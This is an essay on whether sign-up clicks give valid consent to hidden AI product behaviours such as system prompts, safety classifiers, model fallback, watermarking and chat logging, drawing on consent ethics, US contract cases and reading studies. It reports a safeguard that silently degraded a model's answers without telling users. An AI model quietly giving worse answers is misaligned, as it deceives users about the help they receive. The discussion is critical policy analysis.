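# Can users meaningfully consent to hidden behaviours of AI systems?

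## What do AI products do that their users cannot see?

Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to write one word after another. The companies also run software that adds instructions to the conversation, scores messages for risk, sometimes passes a request to a different model, marks the text the model writes, and keeps a copy. Users see little of this. A hidden behaviour is something an AI product does to a user's messages, answers or data that the user cannot notice while using the product.

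Companies mostly justify these practices by consent, since users accept terms at sign-up that allow them, either directly or in linked documents. Doctors, contract lawyers and data protection regulators have argued for decades about how much such consent counts when people have not read what they agreed to. AI products add a difficulty, because some of their practices work less well when users know about them. If a company tells an attacker which message set off a filter, the attacker can reword it and try again.

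### One message, from the click to the archive

A student might ask a chat product how a known security flaw in web servers works. It is an ordinary question for a computing course, but an attacker might ask it too.

Before typing anything, the student accepted the terms. Lawyers use "clickwrap" for terms that a person accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box. These terms form a contract and refer to further documents, the most important being the privacy notice, which states what personal data the company collects and why. Much of the detail is on separate help pages. The system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards, is not part of the contract, and users do not click to accept it. System cards can be very long. The software blogger Simon Willison (2026) put the one for Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 319 pages. They also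 change after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models lists two rounds of revisions in its first sixteen days, including a replacement of the description of a safeguard.

When the student presses Enter, the model receives a system prompt along with the message. This is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and that the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic places one at the start of every conversation in its web, desktop and mobile apps. Its public page *System prompts* gives one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on.

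The published system prompt is more detailed than most users would guess. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers children's medicine doses, political balance, swearing and when to use bullet points. It also lists six reminders or warnings, with labels such as "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", that Anthropic may send the model if a classifier or some other condition triggers them. Anthropic attaches one of these, meant to keep the model to its instructions in long conversations, to the user's own message, so the model may read a passage below the user's question that the user did not write. Anthropic found in tests that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the app's system prompt than when called without a system prompt through the API (the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model).

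A safety classifier also checks the message. This is a separate program that scores messages or answers for risk and can trigger a block or a change of model. Anthropic describes its classifier for suicide and self-harm as a small AI model that scans active conversations. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines and other places to find human support. Users don't see the scan itself, and if it flags nothing, they get no sign that it took place.

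The next step is the choice of model, and companies differ in how much of it they show. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. If the student's question triggers one of them in the app, the company sends the request to a less capable Claude Opus model, and the app shows the student a notice naming the model that answered. Sending a flagged request to a different model from the one the user chose is called a fallback.

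The model label in ChatGPT's menu may not tell users which model replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, "Instant" means GPT-5.6 Luna on the Free and Go plans and a GPT-6 model on Plus. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches to a lesser model. Those switches concern cost and speed, but OpenAI has also switched models for safety. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that moved single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. OpenAI (2025) gave signs of acute distress as an example of what its router is meant to detect. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user has to suspect a switch before thinking to ask. In spring 2026, after a redesign of the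 menu, TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* pointed out that two people with identical screens could be using different systems, and that the control for turning off automatic switching was in a settings menu most people never open.

An AI model can watermark its answers without users seeing any sign of it. The model writes word by word, and where several words would serve equally well, a random number normally picks one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key and the few preceding words in place of that random number. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might still write "overcast" or "grey", and either looks normal to a reader. Over a long passage, though, anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it and estimate how likely it is that the model wrote the text.

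A student using one of OpenAI's own products may see a pause while the company checks an answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that some requests in these areas may go through a further automated check before the response is returned. If the answer passes, it appears late. If it fails, the student may get a message such as "This content can't be shown", wording that OpenAI gave in an earlier version of the article. The company adds that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean it has found a violation. A student using another firm's app built on OpenAI's models might not see even the notice. OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety checks*, suggests showing a loading spinner when a check delays the answer, but a spinner looks the same whatever the cause of the wait.

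Then the product stores the exchange, a practice that goes by the name of logging, with possible later review, reuse or transfer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for its consumer products:

- A chat that the user deletes leaves the visible history at once and Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days.
- If the user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years.
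- If automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the messages and answers for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

In its data retention policy, Anthropic does not mention notifying users whose chats its systems have flagged. A user could have a risk score that is kept for up to seven years and be unable to tell from the screen.

A person may also read the conversation. OpenAI's trained reviewers look at signs of acute distress in teenagers' chats. In rare cases, OpenAI may alert a parent who has linked accounts, sharing only what the teenager's safety requires. When a chat suggests planned violence, mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI calls its criteria for referring such cases flexible because a user may never state the target, means or timing. Users therefore cannot predict which words would lead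 a person to read their chat.

### Four things a company can hide

A company can disclose some facts about an AI product's behaviour while hiding others. It can hide that a practice exists, or admit that it exists without explaining how it works. It can explain both without telling users that the practice applies to the message on their screen. It can also hide which people or requests the practice targets.

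A product can give users two kinds of notice about a practice. Notice of the practice means telling users in advance that the product does a certain kind of thing, as a privacy notice does for storage. Notice in the moment means telling a user that it is happening to their current message, as the fallback notice in the Claude apps does. Accepting the first does not mean a user has received the second, and arguments about consent to AI products often confuse the two.

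AI products can apply different rules to the same words depending on who typed them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an article on the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, says the company refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it has assessed as higher risk and monitors those users across a wider span of context. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model itself. The student with the web server question might get a full explanation on Monday and a refusal on Friday because of something in another conversation on Wednesday. Stricter limits also apply when a user is "known or predicted" to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so an adult could be restricted by mistake.

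The table sets five behaviours against the four things, going by what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Other companies may disclose less.

| Behaviour | That it exists | How it works | That it applies to this message | Whom it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Public, in privacy notices and help pages | Storage periods public; flagging criteria in outline | Little or no sign in the chat, even when a flag lengthens storage | Everyone; longer storage for flagged chats |
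| Watermarking | Public, in announcements and help pages | Method public, key secret | Invisible in the text; a user who knows the model can infer it | All output of the models that support it |
| Blocking | Public | Topics public, thresholds not | Usually visible, as an error or a message | Stricter rules for some accounts; criteria in outline |
| Fallback | Public | Topics public, thresholds not | Visible in the Claude apps; in ChatGPT the user may have to ask | Certain topics, signs of distress |
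| Silent weakening of answers | Public only in a system card | In outline | Hidden on purpose | Certain topics, which the user has no way to test |

Every cell in the first column contains some form of "public". Neither company has tried to deny these practices, and it is wrong to accuse them of total secrecy. More is hidden in the columns further right, which cover the particular message and the particular person. Sign-up terms can do least there, because no one knows at sign-up which messages a filter will catch.

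### Hidden on purpose, hidden in plain sight, and unknown

An AI product can be designed to give worse answers without telling the user. The main case is a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguard silently worsened answers to requests about building frontier AI models, until Anthropic replaced it two days later with a visible fallback. Anthropic also designs its watermarks to go unnoticed by readers, but this is a milder kind of hiding because it openly announces that they are there.

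Other behaviours are public, but few people look them up. Examples include the published system prompts, the storage periods and the menu that stops ChatGPT from switching models. The companies don't intend to conceal these, but the effect is much the same for a user who never visits the page. The two categories also overlap. Anthropic concealed the weakened answers in the chat but disclosed the practice in a 319-page document.

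Some behaviour is unknown even to the developer. Language models do things that no test caught, and companies admit this. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A company can warn users that unknown faults exist, and users can decide to accept that risk, but it cannot ask them to consent to a specific behaviour that it cannot describe. Such behaviour therefore falls outside the question here, however much it matters for safety.

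### Who is on the receiving end

The consumer is the only party the sign-up click clearly covers. The student accepted the terms, can read the privacy notice and can change some of the settings.

AI companies hide some things from developers who build products on their models, and those developers hide more from their own users. Developers often learn more than a consumer would. When a Fable 5 classifier blocks a request through the API, Anthropic returns a reason and a category, and the developer decides what, if anything, to tell the user. Developers can also lose access to a model because of what their customers type. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

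OpenAI recommends that developers send a stable, scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can block one person instead of all of a developer's users. It currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier. A blocked user may have agreed only to the terms of, say, a homework app, and may not know that OpenAI is involved.

Finally, hidden behaviours can affect people who only read the output. If the student pastes the answer into an essay and hands it in, the watermark goes with it, because it lies in the choice of words, and it may survive some editing. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview and open to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and schools. A teacher whose school has access could test the essay, but a classmate who reads it could not, and neither of them clicked to accept any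 terms.

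## When is an agreement valid, in ethics and in law?

Modern ideas about consent come largely from medicine. For centuries doctors hid bad news from their patients and thought this good practice. In 1947, the Nuremberg judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners set out a code that made the subject's voluntary consent essential to research. Since the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, most writers have based the need for consent on autonomy, a person's control over their own life.

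Valid consent is agreement that makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed, but performing the same operation on a patient who has refused is assault.

### Four conditions and two meanings

Medical ethicists usually set four conditions for valid consent. The person asking must disclose the relevant facts. The person agreeing must understand them, agree voluntarily, and be competent, meaning able to make that kind of decision. Flick, who studies the ethics of computing, starts from the same four conditions in a paper on consent in information technology.

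Lawyers have used three standards to judge how much a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires whatever doctors customarily disclose, the reasonable-person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the individual standard requires whatever the particular patient would find relevant. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard, partly because doctors turned out to have no agreed custom. If that standard applied to AI, companies could decide among themselves how much to tell users about filters. A reasonable-person standard would require them to disclose anything an ordinary user would want to consider, such as the chance that an employee reads a chat.

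Some kinds of ignorance do not invalidate consent. A patient can validly agree to take a new drug whose side effects nobody has yet discovered, but the consent fails if the doctor knows of a serious side effect and conceals it. Faults that developers have not found in their models resemble the undiscovered side effects. The safeguard that silently worsened some of Claude Fable 5's answers does not, because Anthropic knew about it and described it only in the system card.

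Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, pointed out that people use "informed consent" in two senses. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits someone else to do something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling the decision. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature from someone over 18. Consent can meet one definition without meeting the other. A well-informed 16-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation but be too young to sign the form, and an adult may sign without understanding any of the form and still meet the hospital's rules for consent.

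A sign-up click is consent in the institutional sense. The dispute is over whether it is ever also an autonomous authorisation, and whether it has to be.

### Consent as the waiver of a norm

Autonomous authorisation is a demanding ideal, and some philosophers think it is the wrong one. Manson and O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) treats consent as a waiver. People already have duties to each other, such as not to cut, pry or deceive. A person who consents sets aside one of these duties for a particular party and purpose. A patient who agrees to have their appendix removed, for example, has not permitted the surgeon to perform other operations.

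If consent works by setting aside a norm, the person consenting does not need to be told every relevant fact. That would be impossible, because an act can always be described in more detail. Manson and O'Neill deny that more specific consent is always ethically better. The request must be intelligible, accurate and honest about the norm it would set aside. Further detail can be kept where the person can easily find it if they suspect abuse.

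An honest company therefore only has to identify what the student with the web server question would normally take for granted and say plainly where it does otherwise. The student may assume, for instance, that no stranger will read the chat. The company does not have to explain the mathematics of a classifier.

Flick applied the idea to the internet in a 2016 article on an experiment at Facebook. In 2012 researchers had altered the emotional tone of what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their news feeds, to see whether the users' own posts would change. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Flick judged that Facebook had failed to obtain the informed consent it needed. She also thought that internet companies could reasonably replace the medical model of consent with a waiver of normative expectations, provided they changed how they asked for consent.

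The waiver view works best where people have settled expectations to waive. Patients have a fair idea of what surgeons may do, but chat products are only a few years old, and users disagree about what is normal. A company could also lower expectations through its own conduct, until a practice that once needed a waiver no longer surprises anyone. So the norms need some basis besides users' expectations, such as the ordinary duties not to deceive people or expose their private affairs.

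### When nobody needs to ask

Competent adults use consent to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights, which is the starting point of Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. Consent matters only for acts of this kind.

Many medical acts don't require full informed consent. A doctor doesn't need permission to glance at a mole on a patient's cheek, but does need it to examine the patient's testicles. Nurses take blood without explaining the remote risks of a clean needle. Even then, no one may hold down a patient who refuses or take advantage of a patient's ignorance. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that informed consent may be a bundle of requirements, some stricter than others.

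A company wrongs no one by choosing which data centre handles a chat message. It also generally owes no one help with breaking into a server, so it can refuse without users' prior consent. But if it pretends to help and deliberately gives a poor answer, it may be deceiving the user. Whether a company needs consent can therefore depend on how it carries out a practice, even when the purpose stays the same.

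According to the encyclopedia's survey, robust consent matters more when an act is risky, touches something private or raises contested questions of value, and when the person doing it has a conflict of interest and little supervision. A stored question about web servers meets few of these conditions. A stored conversation about an eating disorder meets more of them, especially if the company could also use it to improve a product it sells.

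Consent is sometimes a poor way to protect people. In research on anonymised health records, the main danger is a data breach, and few patients can judge how likely that is. Good security protects patients in a way that asking each of them for consent does not. The same is true of much of what AI companies do with stored chats.

### Why an unread click might authorise nothing

The case against the sign-up click is simple enough to set out in steps:

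1. Some things that AI companies do with users' messages, such as having an employee read them, would wrong the user without valid consent.
2. Consent to an act is valid only if the person understands, at least in outline, which act they are permitting.
3. Most users click without reading the terms, and have not learned of these acts in some other way.
4. So most users do not understand, even in outline, which acts they are permitting.
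5. So the click does not make those acts permissible.

A user who signs up knows that a computer program will process their messages in order to answer them, and consents to this. People consent to an act under some description, and users understand the description "the company answers my questions". The argument that a click does not give valid consent applies only to the rest of the documents.

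The third step is a factual claim, and studies of reading behaviour support most of it. Philosophers disagree about the second step. Some think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. If a researcher explains a trial clearly and a volunteer daydreams, the volunteer can hardly complain afterwards. On this view, a company that publishes its practices in plain language has done its part, whether or not users read the page.

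A doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. AI companies are in the same position, since they can assume that most users haven't read their documents. It also matters whether the ignorance is the user's own fault. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent may not bind people who are "non-negligently ignorant of crucial facts". A volunteer who daydreams through the explanation is negligent, but it is hard to call someone negligent for not studying the privacy notice, usage policy and help pages of every app on their phone, since almost nobody does this and they couldn't keep up if they tried.

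What a click must achieve to count as valid consent also depends on why consent matters. If consent is meant to prevent deceit and coercion, honest public documents and an easy way to leave do much to achieve that. But documents that nobody reads do very little if consent is meant to let people govern their own lives. Those who defend click-through terms tend to take the first view without saying so.

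### Blanket assent and the risk of the unread

Contract lawyers met this problem long before the internet, in printed insurance policies and on the backs of tickets. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed a solution in 1960. He conceded that customers don't specifically agree to a form's standard clauses (boilerplate), only to the few terms they have bargained over and the general type of deal. But he argued that they also give "blanket assent" to the rest, as long as those clauses are not unreasonable or indecent and don't undermine the bargain the customer thought they were making.

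Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002), argued that Llewellyn's theory of blanket assent should apply online as it does on paper. They accepted that the internet may give companies more opportunity to exploit consumers, but thought courts could cope by combining blanket assent with the existing rules against unconscionable terms and terms that defeat a customer's reasonable expectations.

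A bolder defence treats not reading the terms as a choice. On this view, people know that they have skipped the terms and that companies write them in their own favour. They go ahead because reading isn't worth the effort, and respecting their choice means holding them to it. Some recent writers on medical consent similarly argue that a patient who knows they understand a treatment poorly, and wants it anyway, has validly consented.

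Economists add reasons why this gamble might be sensible. Standard forms make products cheaper to sell. If a minority of careful shoppers read the terms and buy elsewhere when they are bad, companies may have to offer everyone decent terms.

In *Boilerplate* (2012–13), the law professor Margaret Jane Radin argues that fine print is not a contract at all, and that customers have not given even blanket assent to it. In Radin's view, it is paperwork that comes with a product, and companies use it to remove rights that legislatures gave to everyone, such as the right to take a dispute to court. People cannot weigh the loss of a right they don't know they have. When a reviewer read the book as a new theory of consent, Radin replied in *Of Priors and Disconnects* that consent was not central to it. Radin thinks some mass-market boilerplate should be regulated outside contract law altogether.

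Radin's position is hard to accept in full, because people do knowingly take on unread terms. It would be odd to say that someone who joins a gym has agreed to nothing beyond the price, and blanket assent explains why an unread rule about towels is binding. But Llewellyn's limits matter a great deal for AI products. A customer might expect the terms to let the company store a deleted chat for another 30 days, but not to let it give deliberately worse answers, because good answers are what the customer is paying for.

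The gambling argument has a similar limit, because a person can accept a risk only if they have some idea of what kind of risk it is. Someone who skips the terms of a music service can roughly guess what they contain, such as routine clauses about refunds. But few people signing up to a chatbot would guess that one conversation might change how the model treats them in the next. The careful minority can't do much here either, because shoppers can compare prices and arbitration clauses but not the thresholds of filters that companies keep secret.

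### Defects particular to digital consent

In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), the American privacy scholars Richards and Hartzog sort defective online consent into unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent.

Consent is unwitting when people don't understand the agreement, the technology or the practical consequences. A person can understand one of these without understanding the others. A user might understand the sentence "we may use automated systems to detect abuse" but not know that such a system can produce a risk score that the company keeps for up to seven years.

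By a broad definition, consent is coerced when refusing would cause a person to lose something important or when a company's design pushes people to agree. Philosophers usually define coercion more narrowly, as a threat to leave someone seriously worse off than they are or should be. By that definition, a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a chatbot company is not coercive, because a student who dislikes the terms can close the page and be no worse off. If the student's university has moved its assignments into the product, refusing carries a penalty, and the narrower definition starts to apply.

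Incapacitated consent comes from people who cannot legally or practically decide for themselves, especially children. AI companies often don't know who is typing, so they can't always tell when a user lacks this capacity. A child whom OpenAI's age prediction misses has accepted the same terms as an adult, but the child's consent is less valid.

Richards and Hartzog would keep consent, but they argue that it works best when companies ask for it rarely, when people can easily picture the possible harm, and when they have reason to take the choice seriously. A request for someone's kidney meets these conditions. But people sign up for a chatbot after seeing many similar screens, and any harm from their stored data would come months later.

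Kim (2019), in *Consentability*, sets three conditions for consent: an intentional expression of it, knowledge, and voluntariness. Kim shows how a delay between the agreement and the act weakens them. People judge badly when they agree to something far in the future, and they often regret the decision. With AI products the delay is unusually long. A student who signs up in September is agreeing to let filters that the company may not have built yet handle messages that the student will not think of until March.

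Consentability is the further question of whether the state should let people consent to an activity at all. In the chapter *A Consentability Framework*, Kim ties the answer to autonomy, because the purpose of consent is to protect autonomy. An agreement that would badly damage a person's future freedom therefore needs much stronger evidence of consent than an agreement to buy a coat, and in some cases no evidence should be enough.

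### What US courts require of a click

American courts require much less. For ordinary consumer contracts, they ask whether the company gave reasonable notice that terms existed and whether the customer did something that clearly signalled agreement, but not whether the customer understood the terms.

Most of the leading cases are about arbitration. A company's terms say that customers must take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, a customer sues anyway, the company invokes the terms, and the judges must decide whether the customer ever agreed to them. Besides clickwrap, lawyers refer to browsewrap, where a link to the terms sits somewhere on the page and the company treats continued use as acceptance. Sign-in wrap falls between the two, with a line of text near the button telling users that by signing up they agree to the linked terms.

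*Specht v. Netscape* (2002) influenced later rulings on when users have agreed to online terms. Netscape offered free software with a "Download" button and mentioned the licence only further down the page, where users had to scroll to see it. The federal appeals court in New York held that people who clicked the button had not agreed to the licence, because a reasonably careful user would not have known it was there.

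Fifteen years later, the same court ruled for the company in *Meyer v. Uber*. Uber's registration screen had a line under the button telling users that by creating an account they agreed to the linked terms. Spencer Meyer had not noticed it. The judges ruled that he had still agreed, because the screen was uncluttered and showed everything at once, so a reasonable smartphone user would have noticed the line.

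In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a page with a notice of the terms in tiny grey type and a large, bright "continue" button. The court held that the company needed reasonably conspicuous notice and an unambiguous sign of assent, and had neither. Nothing on the page told users that pressing "continue" meant accepting the terms.

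The Ninth Circuit then applied this test strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), where a customer had gone through four web pages to buy a fitness subscription. The judges found no conspicuous notice on the first two pages. On the last two, they found no unambiguous assent, even if the notice was adequate. One of these pages had a line about "signing up", but the button beneath it read "Continue". Less than two months later, the court reached the same result in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, although one judge urged colleagues to rethink the whole line of cases, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*.

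Not all lower courts have followed the Ninth Circuit's ruling. In 2026 a district judge upheld ClassPass's terms in another lawsuit, over credits that customers could not redeem. Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, describes the decision with some exasperation in his blog post *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026). He had already called for an end to the nicknames in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025), arguing that they did not help the judges decide anything.

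Under these decisions, companies benefit from careful screen design. An AI company that makes users tick a box beside a plainly worded sentence, with the terms one tap away, will satisfy even the Ninth Circuit. The judges in *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), quoted in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), worried that an internet user "may not realize that she is agreeing to a contract at all". A tick box answers that worry, but the user will still not know what is in the contract.

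### The bargain behind the permissive rule

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" of areas of law, which courts often follow though they are not obliged to. Under section 2 of its Restatement on consumer contracts, a standard term becomes part of the contract if the customer agreed to the transaction after receiving reasonable notice of the term and a reasonable opportunity to review it, whether or not the customer read it. In the official comment, reproduced in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the "Totality of the Circumstances"* (Weise, 2025), the Institute concedes that consumers' consent to such terms is "rarely informed", but adds that procedures aimed at informed consent would bring consumers little benefit and might burden them.

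The ALI Adviser's *Adoption of Standard Contract Terms* presents a 2017 draft that describes a "grand bargain", in which companies can add terms easily and courts are supposed to strike out the abusive ones in return. Courts do this mainly through the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets them refuse to enforce a term that is fundamentally unfair or unreasonably one-sided if the customer also had no real choice or could not reasonably have expected it. Under section 6 of the Restatement, a term counts as a surprise when a reasonable consumer would not know of it or appreciate its implications, and so would not take it into account.

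Nearly every term about hidden behaviour meets the surprise half of that test. The other half is harder to meet, because a company can usually give a respectable reason for storing flagged chats or filtering requests. Other sections may constrain companies more. Under section 5, a company that leaves itself wide discretion in its terms must use it in good faith. When it changes the terms for existing customers, it must give them notice and a reasonable chance to refuse the change and carry on under the old terms. That is demanding for products whose safeguards change within days of launch.

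McCoy (2025), in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, doubts that it is fair to bind consumers easily and rely on courts to scrutinise the terms afterwards. McCoy advised on the Restatement and saw its drafters base the text on notice, though they thought notice nearly worthless. Fine print still binds people who never saw it, and the defences are hard to prove. Courts seldom find terms unconscionable. Most consumers can't afford to sue, and arbitration clauses, often combined with a ban on group lawsuits, keep many of the rest out of court. If judges rarely see abusive terms, the promise of later scrutiny gives consumers little protection.

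Some scholars conclude that the law should stop relying on consent. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* (2025), reports that privacy scholars are abandoning the approach in large numbers. Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, instead propose a higher standard, under which the law would recognise consent only where the company that designed the request can produce reliable evidence that the person understood. Europe's data protection law already requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, though it also allows companies to process data on other grounds.

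### One click, judged twice

Suppose the student signs up to a chat product by ticking a box next to the words "I agree to the Terms and have read the Privacy Policy". The screen is uncluttered and links to both documents, but the student opens neither. The privacy policy states that the company may keep flagged conversations for two years. One night the student writes about an eating disorder and thoughts of self-harm. A classifier flags the conversation, and the company keeps it.

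In an American court, the student would probably lose. The notice was conspicuous, the student could have read the policy and clearly agreed by ticking the box, and the company did not lie. A judge would have trouble calling two years of storage grossly one-sided, because the company can say it uses such records to study and prevent harm.

Ethically, the student's consent fails the least demanding condition. The student did not know, even in outline, that the company might keep the conversation because of its subject, and this ignorance was not negligent by ordinary standards. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the company has consent that satisfies the rules but not autonomous authorisation. The consent also fails on the waiver view, since the student never knowingly gave up the expectation that a deleted confession would be gone.

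Whether the company has wronged the student is a separate question. It might have a good reason to keep the record that doesn't depend on consent, such as protecting the student or others from harm. It would then have to defend that reason on its merits, without relying on the ticked box.

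## Do people read and understand notices and click-through terms?

The case against treating a sign-up click as consent rests on the claim that most users click without reading the terms and do not learn in some other way what the company does. Researchers have tested whether people read the terms of software licences, social networks and cookie banners, and more recently they have examined the terms of AI products. A notice can fail because people may not read it, may not understand it, or may understand it but have no useful way to act on what they know. A company can fix any one of these problems without fixing the other two.

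### How many people open the document

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, used browsing records from American households that had agreed to install a program logging every page they visited. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the websites of 66 companies that sold software or gave it away. All the companies posted their licences online, and none required shoppers to accept them at checkout. In 120,545 visits to the companies that charged for software, shoppers opened a licence 55 times, or once in about 2,200 visits. They stayed on the page for a median of 29 seconds, while the average licence had 2,277 words and would take about eight minutes to read.

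Many of those visitors had no plan to buy anything, so the researchers also looked only at people who had started to pay. Over the month, 6 of these 3,534 people (0.17%) opened a licence, and no other definition of a shopper gave a higher share. When Bakos and colleagues published the study in 2014, with data on 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, the share was again one or two in every 1,000. Since opening a licence takes one click, they concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it.

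Clickwrap shows people a link to the terms at the moment they agree, but this does not ensure that they read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Seventy-four percent used the quick-join button to skip the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then had to pass through the terms of service, which included a clause about sharing data with the US National Security Agency and another requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

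In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) ran a second test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to have a kidney surgically removed within six months, instead of giving up a child. Older people tend to tell pollsters that they care about privacy and read policies, but 78% of the participants skipped NameDrop's privacy policy, and the median reader spent 32 seconds on the 4,741-word terms. Of the 500 participants, 417 accepted the terms. When the researchers asked about concerns, four mentioned the kidney and one mentioned a clause that let NameDrop switch on users' cameras and microphones.

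The absurd clauses are the best-known but weakest evidence in this work. The researchers inferred that people had missed a clause because they did not mention it. But 83 of the older participants rejected the terms, and some may have done so because of the kidney clause without writing that down. Others may have noticed it and taken it for a joke, since no court would enforce it. The reading times are stronger evidence, because nobody can read 4,741 words in 32 seconds.

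Even so, about a quarter of the NameDrop participants opened the privacy policy, compared with one or two in a thousand software shoppers. The NameDrop participants were answering a survey, the researchers had asked the older group to evaluate the site, and the option to read the policy had its own button, so experiments of this kind probably overstate how much people read in ordinary life. Self-reports overstate it far more. In a companion survey, older adults claimed to have spent more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up.

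People seem to pay some attention to a short text that they cannot avoid. In an experiment by Steinfeld, described in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's review of earlier work, one group of 64 people saw a checkbox with a link to a policy, and almost 80% of them ticked the box without opening the link. Another group saw the full 451-word policy on the screen and looked at it for close to a minute.

### What it would cost to read everything

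In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long Americans would need to do what privacy notices assume they do. They multiplied the time it takes to read one policy by the number of websites a person visits in a year:

- The median policy on the 75 most popular websites had 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes 10 minutes.
- The average user visited about 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplied by 12, and scaled down because people return to the same sites, that makes 467 + 995 = 1,462 sites a year.
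- 1,462 policies × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours.

The estimate of 244 hours a year for reading privacy policies comes to 40 minutes a day, more than half the time people spent online when the estimate was made. Less typical inputs gave totals from 181 to 304 hours. In an interview with Tkacik (2017), *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, Cranor said that she studied privacy policies for a living and did not spend 244 hours a year reading them either.

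The estimate is rough because nobody had measured how many sites people visit in a year, so McDonald and Cranor extrapolated from weekly and monthly figures. Some sites share an owner and a policy, and a sensible person might care about only a few of them. Even a quarter of the total would be 61 hours, far more than most people would spend.

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for the system that expects people to protect their privacy by reading notices and deciding whether to consent. He argues that it would fail even if everyone were diligent. People deal with too many organisations to manage each relationship separately. Much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data that are harmless on their own, so no single decision to share looks like a mistake. People must also weigh an immediate benefit against a harm that may come years later,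 perhaps through a company they have never heard of.

The argument that privacy policies take too long to read is weaker than it sounds for a single chat product. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies. These averaged 3,346 words, about 50% longer than the average software policy in 2019, but the average one takes only 13 minutes to read. A student who will use a chatbot every day for four years could reasonably spend that long reading its policy.

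Keeping up with a privacy policy is harder than reading it once. Tao and colleagues counted 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every ten or eleven weeks. Anthropic had 24 help articles on privacy besides its policy. Solove's point about scale therefore applies to a single product as well as to hundreds of websites.

### Readers who do not understand

McDonald and Cranor also timed people looking for answers in privacy policies. They gave each of 212 participants one of six policies and asked questions such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. The median participant needed 23 or 24 minutes for policies of about 2,500 words, which an average reader can read in 10 minutes. The questions were multiple choice, so participants spent very little of that time writing answers.

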